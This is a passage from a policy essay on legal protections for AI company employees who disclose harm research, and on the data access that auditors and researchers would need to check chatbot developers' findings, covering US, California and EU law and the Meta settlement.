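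Registering a study's plan might reveal a feature that the company hasn't launched. The register could keep those details sealed until the launch, for a year at most, while still publicly listing the study and the date its results are due.

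## What protects AI company employees who disclose harm research?

Jeffrey Wigand joined Brown and Williamson in 1989 as head of research, to work on a safer cigarette. The company dropped the project and fired him in March 1993. Several months later it sued him for telling a colleague about the terms of his departure, and tried to take away his medical benefits. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

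Wigand made his charges anyway, to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in August 1995. CBS had never signed Wigand's agreement with Brown and Williamson, but it feared that the company would sue it for tortious interference, which here means inducing him to break that agreement. American Journalism Review reports that the network's general counsel ordered the programme to drop the story before the producer had finished checking it. On 12 November the presenter, Mike Wallace, told viewers that CBS couldn't show them a crucial interview, according to History on Trial.

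Brown and Williamson then sued Wigand, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to reveal company information. Mississippi's attorney general wanted his evidence for the state's own lawsuit. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reports that a Mississippi judge decided the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction there, so Wigand gave his deposition. The company asked a court to hold him in contempt. CBS showed the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published the deposition. By then, according to 60 Minutes, the company had hired a public relations consultant to help plant damaging stories about him. Wigand, who had once earned $300,000 a year, became a schoolteacher. The industry's lawsuits against him continued until a deal in June 1997.

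An insider in Wigand's position needs a contract that doesn't forbid the disclosure, and someone they can lawfully tell. Wigand had such a person only because Mississippi had already sued the tobacco companies. An employee who hasn't left yet also needs protection from dismissal. Insiders need documents too, because a company can easily deny one person's memory of a study. Merrell Williams's copies of Brown and Williamson's papers were much harder to deny, but he had to smuggle them out.

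### Why Frances Haugen went to the securities regulator

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has usually protected employees of one industry at a time, often after a disaster. After the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis, it passed strong protections for people who report financial fraud. Haugen used them when she took her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

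Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a company can't retaliate against an employee for reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. SEC rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money.

To use this law, Haugen had to present harm to teenagers as a deception of shareholders, so she alleged that Facebook's statements to investors contradicted its own research. That was a plausible claim against a listed company whose executives often talked about safety and whose growth depended on young users. It would be much weaker against a company that had never said anything to investors about the harm. The false statement also has to be important to a reasonable investor, and one about loneliness might not be, because a chatbot could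 make millions of people lonelier without hurting profits.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that AI workers could get some protection by framing their concerns in the same way. A good lawyer would certainly try this, but users' safety would then depend on whether their injuries cost shareholders money.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing about $2 million in shares he had already earned, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* by AIWI, a Berlin group that supports AI whistleblowers. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate that departing staff also had to keep the agreement itself secret. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and has since removed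 the policy.

That June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. The agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures.

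Meta has shown that these clauses can still restrict what former employees say. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, published a critical book about the company, and Meta enforced an arbitration clause that stopped her from promoting it. At a London event in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook. According to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for every breach. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

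### California's SB 53 and the harms it leaves out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives some AI employees three of the four things an insider needs. The developer of a very powerful model can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and it can't use a contract to prevent such a report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

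SB 53 also favors employees on the burden of proof, which often decides retaliation cases. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

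But reporting concerns about children would not normally be protected, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single, large-scale incidents. It would exclude dependence on a chatbot, even if a million people were affected.

The law also covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear whether this means a small safety team or a large part of the staff. The definition leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. Early drafts included them, but lawmakers narrowed the bill in the first week of September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press. The law does protect covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if the danger is enormous, so the newspaper goes too far when it describes the law as offering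 no protection before harm occurs.

Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for breaking this law, a trivial amount for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the employee can also sue for damages.

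### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect employees who report certain dangers even if no law was broken. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the danger must be "substantial and specific" and must threaten public health, public safety or national security. Koch founded AIWI, so he is not neutral, but the three are right that this test has a long history, since federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees. New York also applies a version to private employers, under which a danger to one person can be enough.

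Under the bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

Congress had taken no action on the bill between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). Congress could also leave employees with less protection. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would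 override state AI laws for three years, which could include SB 53's protections, depending on the wording.

### Protection in Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people than any American law, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. To be protected, they must report a possible breach of EU law, which since August 2026 has expressly included breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened a secure online tool for such reports in November 2025.

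The directive also sometimes protects people who go to the press. They qualify if they have already reported the problem and the authorities didn't act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if they reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Wigand might have met the last condition. But the directive mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most researchers who study ChatGPT and Claude probably work in California.

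### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Company policies can protect disclosures that the law doesn't. In January, OpenAI (2026) adopted a policy that defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's products could harm customers, other people or society. Staff and contractors are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company.

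The policy is weaker on what happens after an employee raises a safety concern. OpenAI's compliance team reviews the concern with relevant experts, but the review isn't a formal investigation. The team may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, which wouldn't help an employee whose study those same people had just shelved.

OpenAI also lists leaks to the media as misconduct and treats taking documents out of its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team tried to find leakers by building a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with staff messages and emails to work out who had seen the leaked information. AIWI relied on press reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

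Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in July 2024. The whistleblowing policy it published in December 2025 is much narrower than OpenAI's. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks. A finding about lonely users would normally fall outside those rules.

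### A shelved study of chatbot dependence

Suppose a psychologist at a chatbot developer in San Francisco finds that one in twenty heavy users has stopped seeing friends and feels unable to cut down. Her managers cancel the follow-up study and shelve her report. She wants to tell a regulator, but the company has never commented publicly on dependence, so it hasn't clearly broken a law.

| Law or policy | Would it protect her? | Why |
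|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Probably not | The company told investors nothing false |
| California's general law | Probably not | She has no illegal act to report |
| SB 53 | No | Dependence isn't a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general law | Perhaps, if she worked there | Dependence might be a substantial and specific danger |
| Federal bill, if Congress passed it | Perhaps | The test is almost the same as New York's |
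| EU law | Perhaps, if she worked there | Shelving the study might breach the AI Act |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, if she worked there | It covers any good-faith concern about harm |
| Anthropic's published policy | Probably not | It covers the company's rules on catastrophic risk |

Small changes to the facts would help the employee. If the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for lonely people, she could reasonably believe that it had misled consumers, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her. In Europe, she could argue that a developer with a duty to assess harmful manipulation can't hide evidence of it.

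Whether the federal bill would protect the psychologist depends on how judges apply an old test to a new kind of harm. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a government employee, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The psychologist's finding is strong on likelihood and timing because the harm is already happening. It is unclear whether losing touch with friends is serious enough. A study that found suicide attempts would almost certainly pass the test. Her lawyer couldn't promise that she would win, and many people with a mortgage would decide not to disclose.

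None of the American laws in the table would protect her if she gave the study to a journalist. Taking a copy would also be risky. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and she has none to report. OpenAI's policy wouldn't protect her either, because it forbids taking documents unless a law protects the person who takes them.

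### The employers' case for confidentiality

According to The Information, AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, also acknowledged that protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly against their employers.

The trade secret argument has some force, because a study of what makes users dependent could also show competitors how to make their chatbots more engaging. The privacy argument is stronger. The psychologist's report might quote users' most intimate conversations, and those users never agreed to let her take a copy home.

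Both are good reasons to restrict who receives a study and what goes in it, but not to stop her from telling a regulator anything. She could leave out the quotations and report how many users were affected without explaining how the model works. The regulator could also keep her report confidential. California, for example, exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law.

A law can protect a researcher for making a report without requiring anyone to agree with it, and a regulator can ignore a weak study. So the law can protect her even when employers are right, as they often are, that managers must be free to drop bad studies and that a researcher whose project was just cancelled isn't the best judge of it.

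A harder objection is that leaks make companies more secretive. Jason Sattizahn says Meta tightened its control of research after Haugen's leak, so her disclosure may have deprived the public of some later studies. A confidential report to a regulator should give a company less reason for secrecy than a front-page story. Insiders also don't usually start with the press. In four of the six named cases that AIWI documents, the employee raised the problem inside the company first. However, AIWI chose well-known cases, so they can't show how often an internal complaint solves the problem without publicity.

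Changing the disclosure rules instead of the whistleblower laws may be the simplest way to protect the psychologist. If developers had to register their studies and publish the results, shelving her study would be illegal. California's general whistleblower law would then protect her for reporting it, whether or not loneliness counts as a substantial danger.

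## What access would let auditors and researchers check the findings?

Even if companies had to publish their harm research, outsiders would need access to more than the report to check the results. How much more they would need depends on the claim.

Anyone with an account can check how the product behaves. In 2025 Arturo Béjar and the computer scientists Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy set up accounts to test Instagram's protections for teenagers. They judged 30 of 47 safety tools to be ineffective or no longer available. Meta said they had misrepresented its work. The study came up at the New Mexico trial, where Béjar and McCoy were key witnesses, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). But test accounts can't show how many real teenagers come to harm.

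Aggregate statistics are totals and averages that a company calculates and hands over, such as the share of users in crisis each week. Outsiders can track them over time and look for contradictions, but have to assume the company counted properly.

Outsiders can redo the calculations if they have the raw data and logs, including individual survey answers, usage records and conversations. For example, an economist with Project Mercury's raw data could test Meta's claim that participants' expectations explained the result.

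To check claims about the company itself, such as why it cancelled a study or whether anyone softened a finding, auditors and researchers need internal documents and interviews with staff. An auditor with only the logs might confirm a published rate and never learn that the company had rejected a definition that gave a rate three times as high.

### Checking a 0.15% rate

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning is a good test of how much data a check needs. Suppose an outsider wants to measure that share to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of users is

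n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.0015 and d = 0.0002, n is about 144,000. Around 216 of those users would show the signs.

The sample has to be this large because the signs are rare. On average, a sample of 1,000 users would contain one or two people who show them, and more than a fifth of samples that size would contain none.

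The 144,000 also have to be drawn at random from everyone who used ChatGPT that week, and only OpenAI has the list of users. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, but people who are planning suicide may be much less willing to do so than other users, and recruiting more volunteers wouldn't fix that.

OpenAI could draw the sample easily, but somebody would still have to check the software that decides which conversations count. If clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about 3 percentage points. Missed cases are harder to find. If one in 800 unflagged users were a missed case, clinicians would have to read the conversations of 8,000 of them to find about ten. It would be quicker to concentrate on conversations the software nearly flagged and weight the results to correct for this. An auditor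 would need the software's scores as well as the logs to do that.

### The auditor in the Meta settlement

Meta's settlement with the states, worth up to $17.1 billion, provides for an auditor with much of this access. Section III of the consent judgment sets out the terms.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices jointly choose the auditor, and were due to do so by late October 2026. Joint selection should exclude anyone too close to Meta, but probably also Meta's most knowledgeable critics.

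Meta pays the auditor, just as listed companies pay the accountants who check their books. This spares taxpayers the cost, but an audit firm that hopes for more work from technology companies has a reason to judge Meta leniently.

The auditor can interview staff and examine systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications as needed to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms. It can't see privileged material, which could be a serious gap because lawyers reviewed so much of Meta's research on children.

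The auditor also cannot investigate past events. It could ask in 2027 whether the new daily time limit works, but not why Meta ended Project Mercury. This is the most damaging restriction in the section for anyone who wants to check Meta's earlier research, though Meta could fairly say that it paid to settle the old claims.

The auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta. But if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, and the auditor can take concerns directly to the states, as Bansal and Hendrix explain.

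The states must keep the full reports confidential, but the judgment also provides for a public executive summary. Some early commentators overlooked the summary. *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law called the audit "not public" the day after the settlement. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, was more accurate in saying that the public was unlikely to see the actual data. The summary might give the error rate of Meta's age checks or report only that Meta had largely complied, but readers could not redo the calculation in either case.

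After finishing the work, the auditor must return or destroy Meta's materials. That protects teenagers' private data but makes the auditor's conclusions harder to re-examine later. Minnesota's settlement with the cigarette companies instead kept the documents where later researchers could read them.

The parties' lawyers left open the most important question, whether the auditor will measure harm. The Wisconsin Department of Justice says it will assess both whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor, read the terms as covering only whether Meta takes the steps it promised, not whether teenagers still use the apps compulsively. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, thought the settlement neither required nor ruled out measuring harm. She wanted the auditor to ask users whether they sleep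 and concentrate better.

Cooper is probably right that the auditor's work plan will settle this. Lawrence doubted that a small committee of state lawyers would know enough to ask the right questions about the plan, and said he would prefer an agency with a hundred staff. The states still got better enforcement terms than New Mexico could get in its own court order, according to Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*.

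The settlement doesn't cover chatbots, including Meta's own, or a research foundation that Meta said it would set up and supply with data. Cooper searched the settlement and found no mention of the foundation, so Meta could presumably abandon the idea without breaking the agreement.

### What happened when access was voluntary

Researchers have relied on such offers before. Social Science One began in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data. Facebook's privacy concerns delayed the main dataset until 2020. The dataset described how users had viewed and shared tens of millions of web links, with random noise added to protect the users' privacy.

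In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left about half of its American users out of data it had given researchers, who had been using the data for more than a year. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Researchers might never have found the error if Facebook hadn't happened to publish that report.

The NYU Ad Observatory tried to avoid depending on Facebook for data by having volunteers install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers who ran the project, including Edelson and McCoy. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the Commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

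Companies can also withdraw tools that researchers rely on. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers when they study subjects such as children's well-being (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Neither tool would have helped much with studying private harms, because a public post rarely reveals how its readers felt.

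The best voluntary arrangement produced the studies of the 2020 American election, including the large deactivation experiment. The outside academics controlled what they published, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, trusted the results but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't think it should be a model for later work.

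Researchers also need to know what else a company changed during an experiment, as one of the election studies shows. It compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one and found no significant effect on political polarisation over three months. In 2024, other researchers pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the experiment, so the "usual" feed differed somewhat from the normal one. The original researchers defended their conclusions. Meta had announced some of these measures publicly, but an outsider would need internal records to determine exactly how each one changed the feed.

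### A legal right to data in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act replaces some of this goodwill with a legal duty. This duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data for studying "systemic risks", which include risks to minors and to mental well-being.

Under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can get data already public on a service. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only the data they need. The Commission has fined X partly for obstructing such access.

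Article 40(4) is the more important provision for harm research because it covers data that isn't public, such as personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation, two examples given by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. A researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the company has its European base, which is usually Ireland. The regulator in the company's country decides whether to approve the researcher and, if it does, sends the company a formal request. The company can then ask for changes or challenge the request, and the two sides may go to mediation, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

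On 28 October 2025, the day the system opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team at two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of seven criteria (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). The team hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because they had sent documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland.

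Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for failing most of the criteria. They treated the application like a request for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security officers. Strict checks make sense for data this sensitive, but a psychologist with no legal support would presumably find the application even harder than these two experienced specialists in this law did.

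Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Around then, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

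Even an approved researcher may disagree with the company about what counts as data, because neither the Act nor the detailed rules defines the word. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to limit "data" to anonymous totals in datasets they have already prepared. If regulators accepted that definition, researchers still couldn't check how the company had produced the totals.

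Researchers also have to know what to ask for. In the tobacco case, Minnesota's lawyers found out by getting the companies' indexes first. European rules similarly require a catalogue of the data each company holds. The European Commission says the catalogues need not be complete and that researchers may request data that isn't in them. Weller called the catalogues so far underdeveloped and highly superficial. Without a better catalogue, a researcher in Dublin would have had trouble requesting Project Mercury, because nobody outside Meta had heard of it.

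### Does Article 40 reach chatbots?

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act's strictest rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The Commission classed it as a very large search engine because it can search the web. Its duties under those rules start in January 2027.

That may leave out the conversations that matter most. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but a teenager who tells ChatGPT that she wants to die isn't necessarily searching for anything. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess, though they acknowledge that the question is unsettled. The argument seems reasonable, since the same model writes the replies whether or not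 it has searched the web, but OpenAI has an interest in a narrower reading.

Under the wider reading, a vetted researcher could ask for the error rates behind OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, or for a random sample of conversations large enough to check the estimates. Access to public data would be much less useful, because most chats are private.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its access to investigate Google's AI summaries of search results, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism* describes only a request for data. Weller's later remarks suggest that the group was still waiting for that data. Anthropic's Claude and Character.AI's chatbots have no such designation, so their European users gain nothing from Article 40 for now.

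### Protecting people who test AI models

Anyone can test a chatbot, but a researcher who does it thoroughly may break the developer's terms of use. For example, a researcher who poses as a suicidal 14-year-old in several hundred conversations is behaving much like a user the developer ought to ban. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two promises to protect such researchers. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for such research, and it would let an independent body such as a university vouch for them or hear their appeals.

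Promises not to sue researchers and not to ban their accounts both matter, because either a lawsuit or a ban can end a study. Facebook stopped the Ad Observatory's researchers by disabling their accounts. Some AI developers already run access programmes for outside researchers, but a developer that picks its own testers can leave out its harshest critics.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that malicious users would claim to be researchers. Requiring people to register and report what they find would deter some of these users, and a developer could still ban anyone who used a dangerous answer or took other people's data. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing study, so a safe harbour written into law would be more dependable.

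*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws that testers find, disclosure programmes at each developer, and a central body to pass reports on to other companies whose models might share the flaw. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers commonly give a company time to fix a security flaw before they announce it.

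The security model fits some harms better than others. If a phrasing gets suicide instructions out of several chatbots, it makes sense to tell the developers privately first. If a chatbot makes people emotionally dependent over several weeks, there is no quick patch, and secrecy mostly keeps users uninformed. A long delay before publishing that kind of finding would protect the developer more than the public.

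### Proposals for AI audits

A safe harbour only gives people better access to the product, but an audit can go further. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether developers follow their own safety rules. The proposal is practical, but such rules mostly concern catastrophic risks. A company could pass the review without anyone looking at its research on lonely users, much as Meta could satisfy its auditor without anyone measuring whether teenagers sleep better.

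Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy head who complained about the company's publication reviews, now runs an institute that promotes auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he and many co-authors published in January 2026, proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims. It includes social harms such as addiction to chatbots among the risks worth examining. It describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous auditing designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor.

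Even a modest audit of harm research would help if the auditor could choose what to examine. The auditor could recalculate a published rate, measure the error rates that OpenAI left out, and compare the studies staff proposed with those the company finished. A company trying to mislead the auditor could still leave a cancelled study off the list of proposals, so the auditor would also need to talk to researchers without their managers present.

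Lawmakers have been reluctant to require any of this. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill in 2025. There is still no agreed way to audit a chatbot for emotional harm, partly because outsiders have had so little data to practise on. Developers can cite this lack of agreement as a reason not to require audits.

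### Who may read the conversations?

Checking harm research on chatbots eventually requires a person, or at least software, to read private conversations. The largest test so far of whether a court will allow this is the copyright case over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had offered the news publishers a sample of that size, then asked to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, reasoning that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

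This ruling was reasonable on the question of evidence, but it offers little comfort to a user who told ChatGPT about an affair. Removing names may not hide who someone is. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. *New York Times* reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches, and people tell chatbots much more than they tell search engines.

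The conversations are also less useful for harm research than one might expect from their number. They date from December 2022 to November 2024, so researchers can't use them to study the effects of the sycophantic update of April 2025. They are a sample of conversations rather than users, so they are poorly suited to checking OpenAI's best-known estimates, which are shares of weekly users. Because of the protective order, an expert who noticed a pattern of dangerous replies couldn't simply publish it.

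Researchers could study harm with much less exposure of users' conversations. The conversations could stay on the developer's computers, where an approved researcher would run an analysis and take away only the totals. Clinicians checking the software's mistakes would have to read some conversations in full, but a few thousand might be enough, and they could read them in a secure room under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor would have to draw the sample, or at least verify how it was drawn, because the developer's sample could be incomplete. Social Science One's researchers worked for more than a year on data that was missing half the American users.

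Asking users for consent would be more respectful, but it would bring back the problem with volunteers if people in crisis refused more often than others. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an accurate count justifies reading some people's conversations without asking them. They could keep the intrusion small, since a random sample of 144,000 from a service with 900 million weekly users is about one user in 6,000. A developer could keep that sample for an auditor for a few months and delete everyone else's conversations as quickly as it liked.
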